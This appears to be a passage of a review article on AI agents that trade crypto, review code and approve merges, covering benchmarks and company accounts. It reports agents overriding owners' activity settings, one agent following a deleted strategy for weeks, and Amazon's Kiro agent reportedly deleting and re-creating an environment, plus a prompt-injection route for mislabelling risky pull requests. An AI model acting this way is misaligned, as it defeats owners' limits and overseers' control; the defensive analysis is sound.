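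The bracket improved results by 39 basis points per position compared with the agents' own exits, with an uncertainty range of 21 to 57. About 60% of the benefit came from positions that had ended in liquidation. The rest came from ordinary positions, where the bracket cut losses or took gains that the agent would have missed. The bracket did not make the fleet profitable. Even the best of the 16 exit rules lost an average of 9.5 basis points per position, although its uncertainty range included a small profit.

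The paper emphasizes those lost gains. In 43.2% of positions, the price moved at least 3% in the agent's favour within 24 hours, yet about half of these positions (49.3%) closed at a loss. Only 13.3% kept half of the largest gain. Chance could produce much the same pattern, even though the figures make the agents look good at entering trades and bad at leaving them. By a rough calculation, about 42% of positions would reach a 3% gain within a day if prices moved at random with the volatilities in the table. Traders also can't identify a peak until it has passed. The bracket's measured benefit is therefore a better guide than the peaks to what the agents could have kept.

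Limits outside the model can also fail. In one 48-hour period, 24 of 35 new positions opened without their protective orders because of an error in a quota on such orders. The agent opened each position in one step and tried to protect it in another. The paper recommends a single order that does both, so that the position doesn't open if the protection fails.

The paper also tests whether another model could spot dangerous orders before they went out. When it flagged one order in ten, the model caught 71 of the 205 that later ended in liquidation, while a simpler statistical method caught 57. The paper describes this result as provisional. The model still missed about two thirds of the liquidations and raised hundreds of false alarms, so it could supplement a leverage cap but could hardly replace one.

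DXRG has since recommended this arrangement to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. DXRG's *Response to Consultation*, sent in 2026, proposes that the model may suggest an order but that fixed software should decide whether to allow it, checking the final order against limits on such things as its size, the total exposure and the age of the data. DXRG acknowledges in the same document that its evidence from the first fleet covers one bounded market over 21 days and does not establish that the design is safe everywhere.

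### When a slider and an instruction disagree

An owner might set trading activity to its lowest level but write "take every opportunity you see" in the agent's strategy. The two fleets handled such conflicts differently. In the first, agents with the activity slider at its lowest setting traded in 3.95% of their decisions if their written strategy was insistent, compared with 1.51% for the others. The text more than doubled their trading but left it far below the 16.8% rate for agents at the highest setting. In the second fleet, written strategies routinely overrode the frequency slider, and agents traded much more often than their owners had set.

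Barton and colleagues conclude that sliders constrained the first fleet and that text took precedence in the second. But according to the earlier paper, the first fleet's sliders reached the model as text in its prompt, so they were written instructions too. Under the prompt's rules, some of an owner's high-priority instructions, such as an order to sell at once, also overrode the sliders. The only controls an agent could not override were in the software that checked its orders, which enforced a maximum trade size, a slippage limit and a list of permitted tokens. The agent also could not withdraw the owner's money.

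A slider that works through the prompt can fail just as other instructions can. In tests before launch, the laboratory added percentages to the prompt suggesting how often agents at each activity level should do nothing. The agents treated these as targets, and those at level 5 traded in 8.3% of decisions, less than the 10.7% at level 3. Barton and colleagues restored the intended order by replacing the numbers with comparisons. Owners who see a slider at 5 cannot tell whether a program enforces the setting or a model interprets it, so the platform should tell them.

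An agent can also keep following instructions after its owner deletes them. One agent in the second fleet opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later. The new instructions were in place, but the old ones apparently survived in the agent's memory, so changing the text did not fully revoke the authority the owner had given.

Specific instructions seem to work better than vague ones. In the first fleet, owners who wrote down exit conditions or changes to particular settings were 4.2 times as likely to end in profit as those who told their agents to outperform or pick winners. The September paper repeats the 4.2 figure but compares these owners with the median, so the original definition is safer to use. Among 87 owners who used only the sliders and strategy form and never chatted with their agents, 41% (about 36 people)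 made a profit, though these owners may have been more careful investors to begin with.

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six frontier models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. Software prevented the models from putting more than 15% of an account into one market or spending money they didn't have, but advice on sizing positions and managing risk appeared only in the prompt. After 57 days, every model had lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of its account.

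*Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models frequently ignored the advice, while the hard limits held. But the 15% limit applied to each market separately, so it couldn't prevent a series of smaller losses. Stopping an agent after it has lost 10% of the account requires a limit on the total loss.

Prompts can influence how agents trade. In Wang's stock-market benchmark, the written 30% cash rule cut the agents' exposure, and DXAP agents followed a written leverage figure closely. Agents seem to follow a clear number more reliably than advice to be careful. But even a clear number in a prompt can fail, so a limit that an agent must never exceed should still be set in the account itself.

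### Whether a better model would have helped

To test this, the laboratory recorded 416 real situations from the second fleet over seven days in June and gave the same information to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and two versions of Qwen3.7. It then measured regret, which is how much worse each decision was than the best one available. Average regret for the three models ranged from 263.27 to 264.37 basis points, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance.

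In a second test, the models had to make a trade in each of 280 situations, and the laboratory repeated each situation three times. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of the situations, and the Qwen models did so in about 90% to 95%. None of them chose better than chance, but Claude Fable 5's greater consistency would make it easier to supervise, because an owner who saw it make a trade could better predict what it would do in the same situation.

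The replay covers only short-term crypto trades, where there may be little for any model to predict, and two of the three models came from the same family. The replay also held each situation fixed, so it couldn't test whether one model would manage an account better over several months. A stronger model might still be better at noticing a stock split or following complicated limits. For the trades in the replay, though, the laboratory had little reason to pay for one. Running all 416 situations cost $203.61 with Claude Fable 5 and $8.25 with Qwen3.7-plus.

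## Agents that review code

A stronger model makes a clear difference in code review, though it made no measurable difference to DXRG's crypto trades. The defects are already in the code when the agent reads it, and a person or a test can often confirm them. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found that a model from July 2026 caught 71.9% of known bugs, while one from February caught 47.7%.

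Results from working projects are less favorable. Developers leave most of the agents' suggestions unused, and reviews that involve agents are often faster but not clearly better. These results are partly due to the studies covering older agents and to what they count. In most of these projects, agents only comment or propose changes and people decide what to merge, although some companies now allow merges on an agent's approval.

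### How a review runs

Atlassian, a company that makes tools for software teams, describes its own review agent in *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026). The agent starts when a programmer opens a pull request. It copies the repository and collects the changed lines, the pull request's title and description, and the related entry in Jira, Atlassian's system for tracking tasks. A language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet during the study) then drafts comments, following the company's written guidelines on what to look for.

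The draft comments go through two filters. One model checks that each comment fits the code change, which should remove comments about problems that don't exist. A smaller model, which Atlassian calls a comment ranker, then predicts whether the comment will lead the programmer to change the code. Atlassian trained it on more than 50,000 earlier comments and whether each had led to a change, so that it could block vague remarks such as "needs improvement". Atlassian intends it to replace several filtering rules. The agent posts the remaining comments beside the relevant lines, about two per pull request. Some include replacement code that the programmer can apply directly.

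Other agents gather more evidence first. CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial agent, maps how parts of the code depend on one another and runs more than 25 tools that look for common mistakes and security holes. It can also read past issues and search the web, according to Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*

In tests of ten models, Yang and colleagues found that agents with access to a whole repository spent 75% of their turns reading and searching and only 8% running code. Running code takes longer than reading it but can settle a question. In one case, Claude Opus 5 installed the developer tools for a Windows program and built a small test, which proved that the published version would be missing a file.

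Agents' review comments rarely start a discussion, although people often discuss a comment before deciding what to do. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that 85% to 87% of the conversations agents started ended after the first comment. When developers do reply, the agent may not handle the reply well. One agent offered to create pull requests, which it couldn't do. CodeRabbit can store developers' corrections for later reviews, but one developer had to remind it of an earlier request about where to report a problem.

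An agent also has to check whether the programmer's next version fixes the defect. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested this over several rounds of review with models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Existing review methods struggled when the evidence for a defect emerged gradually from the discussion and revisions.

### False alarms and missed defects

A review agent can report a problem that isn't there (a false positive) or fail to report one that is (a missed defect). Two measures describe these errors:

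precision = correct comments / all comments posted

recall = defects found / all defects present

Suppose a set of pull requests contains ten defects. An agent posts 30 comments, and eight of them identify different defects. Its precision is 27% and its recall is 80%. If the agent posts only the eight comments it is most confident about, perhaps five will be correct, which raises precision to 63% but cuts recall to 50%. Programmers have 22 fewer comments to read, but three more defects go unreported.

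The trade-off arises because some real defects look doubtful and some false alarms look convincing, so a stricter standard removes some of both. An agent can improve both measures by gathering better evidence, for example by running the code, but with the same evidence, improving one usually worsens the other.

Commercial tools differ widely in how they balance precision and recall. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) compared 15 of them between February and April 2026 and found a median precision of 63.4% and a median recall of 35.5%. CodeRabbit had the highest recall, at 48.9%, but ranked 14th in precision, at 51.2%. Graphite ranked second in precision and 14th in recall.

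A team that upgrades the model behind its review agent may get fewer false alarms but miss more defects, even if the rest of the software stays the same. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with several models. With Claude Opus 4.6, recall was at least 23% and precision, the share of comments that were correct, was at most 8%. With the newer Opus 4.8, recall fell to 13% and precision rose to 16%.

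Filters can also block useful comments. Lin and colleagues trained small models to predict which CodeRabbit comments developers would reject. The best model flagged 87% of the rejected comments, and 68% of the comments it flagged had been rejected. If developers reject 56 of every 100 comments, roughly the share in the study, this filter would block about 49 of those 56 and about 23 of the other 44, which developers accepted or thought worth discussing.

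False alarms waste time and can lead programmers to ignore the agent. Missed defects matter more when nobody else checks the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that at one company, the share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with a human review fell from 89% to 68%.

### What newer models find

Each of the 1,000 review tasks in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, CRBugBench, contains a known bug from one of 98 public repositories. Human reviewers had caught about half of the bugs before the code was merged, and the rest were found later. The agent received the repository as it was when the bug was introduced, but was not told that there was a bug. It ranked its findings by severity, and three other models then judged whether any of the top five matched the known bug.

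Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those they had missed. A review took about ten minutes and cost $2.97.

| Model | Comments per review | Known bug ranked first | Known bug in top five | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3 | 36% | 48% | $1.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.8 | 39% | 58% | $1.76 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.3 | 42% | 72% | $2.97 |
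| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 37% | 57% | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.1 | 37% | 56% | $0.62 |

*Averages of the results that Yang and colleagues report for bugs found before and after merging.*

Much of the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 comes from longer lists of comments. Opus 4.6 usually stopped after two or three, so it rarely used all five chances to name the bug. The share of reviews that ranked the known bug first rose by only six percentage points. But list length doesn't explain all of the improvement. When Yang and colleagues asked Opus 4.8 for more comprehensive reviews, it wrote nearly five comments per review and found 64% of the bugs, well short of Opus 5.

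The benchmark does not count false alarms. Only one of Opus 5's six comments needs to match the known bug, and the other five could be real defects or a waste of the programmer's time. The 71.9% is good evidence that the agent can find bugs, but it doesn't measure how much a team would have to read to benefit from them.

Agents also did worse on company code. When Yang and colleagues added 800 tasks from two very large private repositories, performance fell by up to 25.5%. In the private code, 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the public projects. That difference explained about a fifth of the drop in performance. Training data may explain some of the rest, since models could have seen the public projects and their later fixes but not the private code.

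Across six leading models, agents opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of reviews and commented on that file in 80.2%, but they identified the bug in only 56.2%. Sometimes they trusted what the programmer had written about the code. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a condition did not do what the description and a note in the code said it was meant to do, yet every model approved of it. This weakness is especially worrying when AI also writes the code, because a confident but wrong description can mislead the reviewing agent.

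Scores are much lower on other late-2026 benchmarks. For *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built 584 tasks from known defects. The strongest systems they tested found about a third of the defects, and Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. In *PROBE* (2026), Claude Opus 5 audited five repositories and found 21.2% of 755 known bugs, with a precision of 10.0%.

These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the benchmarks use different bugs and give agents different tasks. The precision figure in *PROBE* also probably understates how many findings are correct. It counts a finding as correct only if it matches a bug on the reference list, so a real bug that the maintainers never fixed counts as a false alarm. But a maintainer sorting through the findings still needs to know that nine out of ten won't match a bug the project chose to fix.

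### How much of the advice developers use

Another way to judge agents' comments is by how often developers adopt their suggestions. Zhong and colleagues collected 278,790 review conversations from 300 public GitHub projects between 2022 and November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 suggestions from agents that included replacement code, compared with 56.5% of the 25,673 suggestions from people.

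That amounts to about 14,600 adopted suggestions from agents and 14,500 from people, but agents also made more than six times as many suggestions that went unused. People offered replacement code less often, in 21% of the conversations they started, compared with 57% for agents.

Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted only if a later change altered the same line and brought it closer to the suggested code, nobody undid that change, and the project merged the pull request. This definition misses some comments that helped improve the code. In a sample of 383 unused agent suggestions, 28.7% were incorrect, but in another 24.0% the developer had fixed the problem in a different way.

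Adopted suggestions from agents made code longer and more complex than those from people did. On average, agents' suggestions added 0.22 statements (single instructions) to a program, compared with 0.11 for people's. Agents' suggestions added roughly one branch, a point where the program can take different paths, for every ten suggestions, while people's added almost none. These effects are small and don't necessarily mean worse code, since a check for missing data adds a branch but may prevent a crash. The measurements covered only 3,382 suggestions, and only six of the 111 measures differed significantly.

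Lin and colleagues studied developers' replies to 31,073 CodeRabbit comments from 239 public repositories between September 2023 and September 2025. Developers accepted 36.4% of these comments, rejected 56.3% and discussed the other 7.3% with colleagues. The researchers classified a sample by hand and used GPT-5.1 for the rest.

| Reason for rejection | Share of rejections | Example |
|---|---|---|
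| False alarm | 43.3% | The agent warned of an endless loop that the server already prevented |
| Deliberate compromise | 23.7% | It asked for error handling in an early prototype |
| Developer's preference | 18.3% | It offered a shorter version of code that the developer found readable |
| Outside the scope of the change | 10.0% | It questioned a styling method in a change meant only to reorganise a component |
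| Already handled | 4.7% | It raised a problem that the project was already tracking |

*Reasons that Lin and colleagues found for 17,500 rejections.*

Of the comments that developers rejected, 42% were technically valid but conflicted with what the developer wanted. About a third of all comments with replies were invalid. That figure relies on developers' judgement, which can be mistaken, and one Atlassian engineer later admitted that the AI had been right.

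The agent misread the code it was reviewing in 43.4% of the false alarms and misunderstood the system's overall design in a similar share. Better access to the repository may help with the design errors but probably not with the misreadings. CodeRabbit improved during the study, and its acceptance rate rose by about half a percentage point a month.

The study leaves out more than 90% of CodeRabbit's comments because nobody replied to them. Developers who agree with a comment can just fix the code, while those who disagree have more reason to explain why, so the true rejection rate may be lower. An older study of Google's review tool, *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024), supports this. Developers gave explicit feedback on only about 10% of the tool's comments but changed their code in response to about 40%. But some of the developers who didn't reply to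 CodeRabbit may have been ignoring it.

Atlassian reports a much smaller gap between its agent and people. Programmers changed the lines in question after 38.70% of the agent's comments and 44.45% of human ones. These figures come from less than one week in July 2025, and the measure is looser than Zhong and colleagues' because the new code doesn't have to resemble a suggestion. Atlassian also trained its filter to select comments that would lead to changes, so a high rate is partly a result of that training.

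Such a filter may favour comments that are easy to act on. Correcting a misspelled name takes seconds, while fixing a faulty design could take a week and is easier to put off. An adoption rate counts both kinds of comment equally, so a team could raise it by posting more trivial comments and fewer important ones.

Developers can mark a review comment as resolved without changing any code, so the share of resolved comments can mislead. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), an early company study, developers marked 73.8% of a bot's comments as resolved but made far fewer code changes than that figure suggests. Part of the difference is because one change can settle several comments.

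### Faster decisions without clearly better reviews

The same group at Queen's University in Canada also studied how agents affect the whole review process. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.02 million pull requests in 207 public projects from May 2022 to February 2026. It compares each project before it used AI reviewers, while it used simpler AI tools that only commented on the changes, and after it began using agents.

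Reviews became faster in most projects. In the 46% of projects that adopted AI gradually, the time to a decision fell by 2.5 days per thousand changed lines, from 8.5. In the 32% that made little use of the simpler tools but adopted agents quickly, it fell by 4.5 days, from 10.4. The remaining 22% had relied heavily on AI since the simpler tools, and their review speed did not change significantly.

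Dividing review time by the number of lines could exaggerate the gain, because a 2,000-line change reviewed in two days counts as twice as fast as a 1,000-line change reviewed in two days. Agents also tended to work on larger changes in the projects that sped up. But reviews started by an agent in those projects were less likely to last more than two days, whatever their size, so at least some of the gain is probably real.

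Zhong and colleagues judged quality by counting "review smells", warning signs such as very large changes or missing explanations. The frequency of smells did not change significantly in the projects that sped up. In the early heavy users, it rose by 8.0 percentage points with the simpler tools and was still 4.4 points above the original level after agents arrived.

Most of the increase came from one smell, in which a single reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. An agent that reviews everything will produce this smell even if its reviews are excellent. The count is therefore weak evidence of whether quality fell or held up, and the study didn't measure how many bugs reached users.

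The strongest evidence for agents in everyday work comes from a study by Atlassian, which used its agent in more than 1,900 repositories for a year. Pull requests with comments from the agent took a median of 14.35 hours to complete, 30.8% less than the 20.73 hours for those without. They also had 35.6% fewer human comments. Quick feedback lets a programmer fix a mistake before starting on something else. Some engineers also said the agent caught errors that would have broken their software.

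Atlassian did not assign the agent to pull requests at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues therefore also compared weekly figures from the year before the full rollout with those from the 24 weeks after it. Completion times and human comments fell significantly. This makes it less likely that the agent simply commented on easier changes, but other changes at Atlassian around the same time could have contributed.

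The drop in human comments could mean that the agent saved reviewers work or that they checked less carefully. In a separate test on past pull requests, the agent made a comment similar to a human reviewer's in only 7% of cases, so it was probably not just making the same points before people could. Reviewers may have stopped making minor remarks, but they may also have missed problems they would once have raised.

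Projects are less likely to merge pull requests reviewed only by agents than those reviewed only by people. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues examined 3,109 pull requests from a collection of code written by AI agents. Among those whose reviews contained comments but no formal decision, projects merged 45.20% of the 281 that only agents had reviewed, compared with 68.37% of the 1,176 that only people had reviewed.

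Maintainers may not spend time reviewing a pull request they don't intend to merge, which leaves only an agent's review. The difference in merge rates may therefore have little to do with the quality of the agents' comments. A lower merge rate also isn't necessarily bad, since reviewers are supposed to stop harmful changes.

Chowdhury and colleagues suspected that noisy feedback led people to abandon pull requests. They searched the agents' comments on 98 abandoned pull requests for keywords that signal important problems, such as crashes, security holes and slow performance. In 60.2% of the pull requests, at most 30% of the comments contained such a keyword. But they didn't do the same for merged pull requests, which may have had just as much noise. The result suggests that many of the comments were unimportant, but it can't show that they caused anyone to abandon the work.

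People and agents may do better together than either does alone. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, people were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, while agents were better at finding severe bugs. People had caught about half of the known bugs before the code was merged, and Claude Opus 5 found 64.2% of the rest, so the researchers estimate that together they would have caught 82.1%.

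This estimate assumes that people would review just as carefully when they can see the agent's comments, but they may not. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier controlled experiment in which AI-written reviews shifted expert programmers' attention. The programmers found more minor problems but did not find any more of the serious ones, and saved no time. A team could reduce this risk by having people read a change before they see the agent's comments, although the review would be slower.

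Yang and colleagues recommend that each team test agents on its own past bugs. The team can restore its code to the point where each bug entered, run the agent and count how many bugs it finds. It can repeat the test whenever the model changes. To measure false alarms, the team would also need experienced programmers to check a sample of the agent's other comments, since some may describe real bugs that nobody has found yet.

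## Letting agents approve and merge code

Many software teams require someone other than the author to approve a pull request before it can merge. Several companies now let an agent give that approval for changes they consider low-risk. At some, the change can then merge automatically, while at others a person still has to merge it.

### Why reviewers fell behind

These companies argue that people can no longer review all the code that AI helps to write. The best evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a study by Hao He and colleagues that followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Ten months later, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2.

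AI may not explain the whole increase. When the researchers compared developers who used AI with colleagues who didn't in the same month, they put the gain at about 1.5 times. Whatever the cause, the company's pull requests grew 3.1 times while its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

Reviewers mostly coped by commenting less. The share of pull requests that got written comments from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at around 50%. Pull requests that did get comments took longer to finish. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of them took more than about 63 hours. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026.

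The thinner reviews had no visible effect on quality. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before, and programmers were not unusually likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but neither measure would detect unnoticed bugs or code that is hard to maintain.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a weaker pattern in public repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with such traces. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it.

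When reviews were mandatory in the largest repository at Vercel, a web hosting company, people approved more than half of pull requests without comment, and 18% in under five minutes. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* calls these reviews "theater". That goes too far, because a reviewer can read a small change carefully and find nothing to say about it.

### How a risk-tier system works

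A risk tier is a class of changes that share one approval rule because mistakes in them would do similar harm. The simplest system has two tiers, one that an agent may approve and one that a person must approve. Meta's RADAR system is more elaborate. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720.

Vercel's system first has Google's Gemini model read a change's title, description and changed lines and label it HIGH or LOW risk. The model must quote lines from the code before giving the label, which makes it less likely to rely on a misleading description. Vercel wants it to err towards HIGH, since a false HIGH leads only to an unnecessary review, but it still labels only 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes as HIGH. Two fixed rules catch some of the changes it misses by requiring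 a person to approve any change to 100 or more files and any change to certain protected parts of the code.

Meta instead uses a statistical model to predict how likely each change is to cause a production incident (a failure in the live service). A threshold of P20 lets through only the safest 20% of changes. The default for code written by people is P5. Changes from Meta's AI coding tool normally have to meet P20, but some qualify at P50 if they come from a runbook with a strong safety record. A runbook is a prewritten prompt for one kind of change, such as removing unused code.

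A runbook earns this trust through its record over the previous 60 days. It must have caused no production incidents, had few reverts and human rejections, and merged enough changes to make that record meaningful. Meta also caps how many changes each runbook can merge in a day, which limits the damage if a runbook with a good record starts to go wrong. The caps range from 10 to 2,000 changes.

Next, an agent reviews the code for actual mistakes, whereas classification estimates how much harm a mistake could do. Meta's review agent has to place every part of the change in a safe category, such as documentation or added tests, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of a bug or a security hole disqualifies the change. Vercel's workflow is looser at this step, because a LOW label is enough for approval.

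A low-risk change with no problems can then merge once it passes its automated tests. Meta delays merging changes written by bots, and a person can still reject them during the delay. It lets some changes written by people merge before a person reviews them.

The agent sends every other change to a person, usually with its reasons attached. It may find nothing wrong with a change to the login system, for example, but still lack the authority to approve it.

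An attacker could also hide instructions in a pull request to make the model label a dangerous change LOW. Vercel guards against this by stripping invisible characters from the text, giving the classifier no tools and never letting it approve changes from first-time contributors. Vercel says the worst case is the approval of one low-risk change, but the damage could be much greater if the attack got a high-risk change labeled LOW.

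### How four companies draw the line

Three other companies have published similar accounts. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, wrote *AI is approving our pull requests*. Bates describes the system at Customer.io, which sends messages for other businesses, in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*. Stark (2026) covers Ona, which sells coding agents, in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*.

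| | Vercel | Intercom | Customer.io | Ona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests an agent approves alone | 58% in its largest repository | Over 19% in its two main code bases | Over 60% | Not reported |
| What must go to a person | Authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure; very large changes | Changes that are too big, complex or broad | Architecture, infrastructure and breaking changes; complex changes with too little evidence of safety | 1,000 or more changed lines; database migrations, data formats, infrastructure, authentication, monitoring and audit logs |
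| Who may change the rules | No named owner; engineers can contest a label | Engineers refine the agent's guidance | Not stated | The platform team, with approval from the head of product design and engineering |
| Arrangements for auditors | A written risk assessment for every change | Early talks with its auditor; a searchable record of every approval | Not stated | A person merges every change |
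| Speed | Average time to merge fell from 29 to 10.9 hours | Approval about five times faster than by people | 33 minutes to merge, against 3.5 hours before | Median lead time fell from 4.1 to 1.1 hours |
| Reverts or incidents | No reverts among 671 changes | No reverts in a pilot of just over 100 changes | No incidents after 500 changes | Not reported |

*From the companies' own accounts. Customer.io's 33 minutes covers only changes that the agent approved.*

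The companies mostly agree on which subjects are dangerous but disagree about how large a change an agent should handle. Intercom's agent refuses large changes, while Ona's accepts anything under 1,000 lines. North (2026), who works at the backup company Rewind, argues in *Review is the bottleneck now* that size is a poor indicator of risk. North's example is a 12-line database change that could lock a table of 50 million rows and take the service down. Rewind has a similar system, and its agent reviews changes of up to about 10,000 lines. A lower limit still seems wise, since Yang and colleagues found that agents miss more bugs in large and varied changes.

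At Customer.io, the agent first judges how complex a change is, then how sensitive the affected code is, and finally looks at evidence such as tests. Good tests can justify more confidence in a complicated change, but they don't make it simple. In one case, a programmer wrote a job that sent data about inactive users to an outside service. The job needed only an ID and some activity figures, but the data object it sent also contained names and email addresses. The code passed its tests, but the agent traced the data through the program and referred the change to a person.

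Ona has the clearest rules about who controls the limits on what agents may approve. Programmers can't declare their own changes low-risk, and replacing the AI model counts as a material change to the policy. This is sensible because a new model may miss more bugs. Rewind's agent can't edit its own prompts or policy, and a person must approve any change to who may approve future changes. Without such a rule, an agent could widen its own authority through an ordinary pull request.

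Many customers want proof that a software supplier controls changes to its code. A common form is a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses a company's controls over things like security. Vercel says such standards require a consistent, documented approval process but not a human reviewer. Ona treats the person who merges a change as its approver for audit purposes. Rewind requires a person to merge anything a bot wrote, so that no bot can both write and ship a change. Intercom brought in its auditor, Schellman, before expanding its system, and says the two worked together to confirm that the records would meet the requirements. None of the companies quotes an auditor's conclusion, so these arrangements show only what the companies expect auditors to accept.

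Before letting the agent approve anything, Vercel had it silently label changes for about three weeks while the team adjusted the prompt. Vercel then showed engineers the labels and let them object. It planned to stop the trial if the revert rate passed 5.1%, three times its normal level, if rollbacks of the live site tripled, or if the team turned against it. The revert limit was loose, because if half of all pull requests skipped review, roughly 7% of those would have had to be reverted before the overall rate reached 5.1%.

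The gains in speed are large but hard to attribute to agent approval alone. Ona changed how it assigned reviewers at the same time. It merged 4,149 pull requests in four weeks, up from 1,316, with roughly the same number of people. Its rules encourage programmers to submit smaller changes, so part of that increase may be the same work split into more pull requests. At Customer.io, high-risk changes that went to people took about a day, longer than the 3.5-hour baseline, so the time saved across all changes is unclear.

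The strongest argument for risk tiers may be their effect on the changes that people still review. At Vercel, large high-risk pull requests got a first human review after 9.0 hours instead of 24.7. Reviewers raised security concerns in 27.2% of high-risk reviews, up from 6.3%. But the share of high-risk changes that they approved with little apparent scrutiny barely changed, from 12.4% to 11.9%. The only change that caused an incident during the trial was a faulty redirect that the classifier had labelled HIGH and a person had approved.

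### What the revert rates can show

Intercom reports that its teams reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its backend code, compared with 5.39% of those written by people. This comparison of AI and human authors is weak evidence about who should approve the code. Agents produce over 93% of Intercom's pull requests but approve only about 19% alone, so people must still approve most of the AI-written code. The few changes that people write may also be the hardest, which could explain some of the difference in revert rates.

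Intercom may be the unnamed company in He and colleagues' study. It sells a similar product, and its chief technology officer also set a goal last year of doubling productivity within 12 months, so the two accounts shouldn't count as independent evidence.

Meta reports that changes that went through RADAR had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the incident rate of those that didn't. But RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause trouble. In an example from Adams and colleagues, Meta's risk score flags 10% of changes, and these include 60% of the changes that cause incidents. The other 90% include only 40% of them, so even before any code review, incidents are more than 13 times rarer among the unflagged changes than among the flagged ones.

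The paper acknowledges that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random. It also calculates its rates per change reviewed, although RADAR merged only 62% of those changes. If some of the rest never merged, nobody could have reverted them, and the rates look lower than they should. The paper also reports that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", but a time cannot fall by more than 100%.

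Vercel's comparison is fairer because it covers only low-risk changes. None of the 671 that skipped review needed a revert, compared with two of the 513 that people reviewed (0.39%). Even if human review made no difference, both reverts would have fallen in the reviewed group about 19% of the time. Vercel calculates that the true revert rate for unreviewed changes could be as high as 0.6%, so those changes could still be worse than the reviewed ones. The groups also weren't random, because engineers chose which low-risk changes to have reviewed and may have picked the ones they were unsure about.

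A small trial with no failures is even weaker evidence. If 1% of changes were faulty, a pilot of 100 changes would have about a 37% chance of containing no faulty ones. Rewind reports that people agreed with about 99% of its agent's approvals when they reviewed the same changes. If those people would have approved nearly all such changes, an agent that approved everything could score almost as well.

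A better test would classify each change by risk, then randomly send half of the low-risk ones to an agent alone and half to an agent and a person. The company would follow both groups for several months and count bug fixes and incidents as well as reverts. It would keep each change in its original group even if an engineer asked for an extra review, since moving it would bring back the selection problem.

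The test would have to be large because failures are rare. A company would need about 6,000 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the revert rate from 0.39% to 0.78%. Vercel's repository gets a little over 400 pull requests a week, so the trial would take more than half a year even if every pull request were low-risk. Meta has enough volume for such a trial. It could also compare changes just either side of its risk threshold, which should be nearly alike except for who approves them.

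### Copilot approvals on GitHub

Since September 2026, GitHub, which hosts code for much of the software industry, has let its Copilot agent give approvals that count towards a repository's merge requirements, so teams can use agent approval without building their own system. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* describes the feature as a public preview that is off by default. Every Copilot review now assesses whether the change is ready to approve, but this assessment has no effect on merging unless an administrator turns approvals on.

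Administrators can control the setting for a whole enterprise, an organisation or a single repository. They can also choose which file paths Copilot may approve, so a team could include its documentation and leave out its payment code. File paths are a crude way to tier risk because a change's location doesn't show everything the change does. Customer.io's data leak, for example, could have been in an ordinary-looking file.

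If someone pushes new code after Copilot has approved a pull request, GitHub dismisses the approval, and the team can ask Copilot for a new review. Without the dismissal, a programmer or another agent could get approval for a harmless version and then add something dangerous before the merge. If a repository requires only one approval, Copilot's may be enough, so a team that wants a person involved should require a second.

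### Amazon's outages and the disputed sign-off rule

Amazon has reportedly moved in the opposite direction after failures linked to AI tools, but it disputes much of the story. Part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, stopped working in December 2025. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* and CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* both cover a Financial Times investigation of the outage, which reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had decided by itself to "delete and re-create the environment" it was working on.

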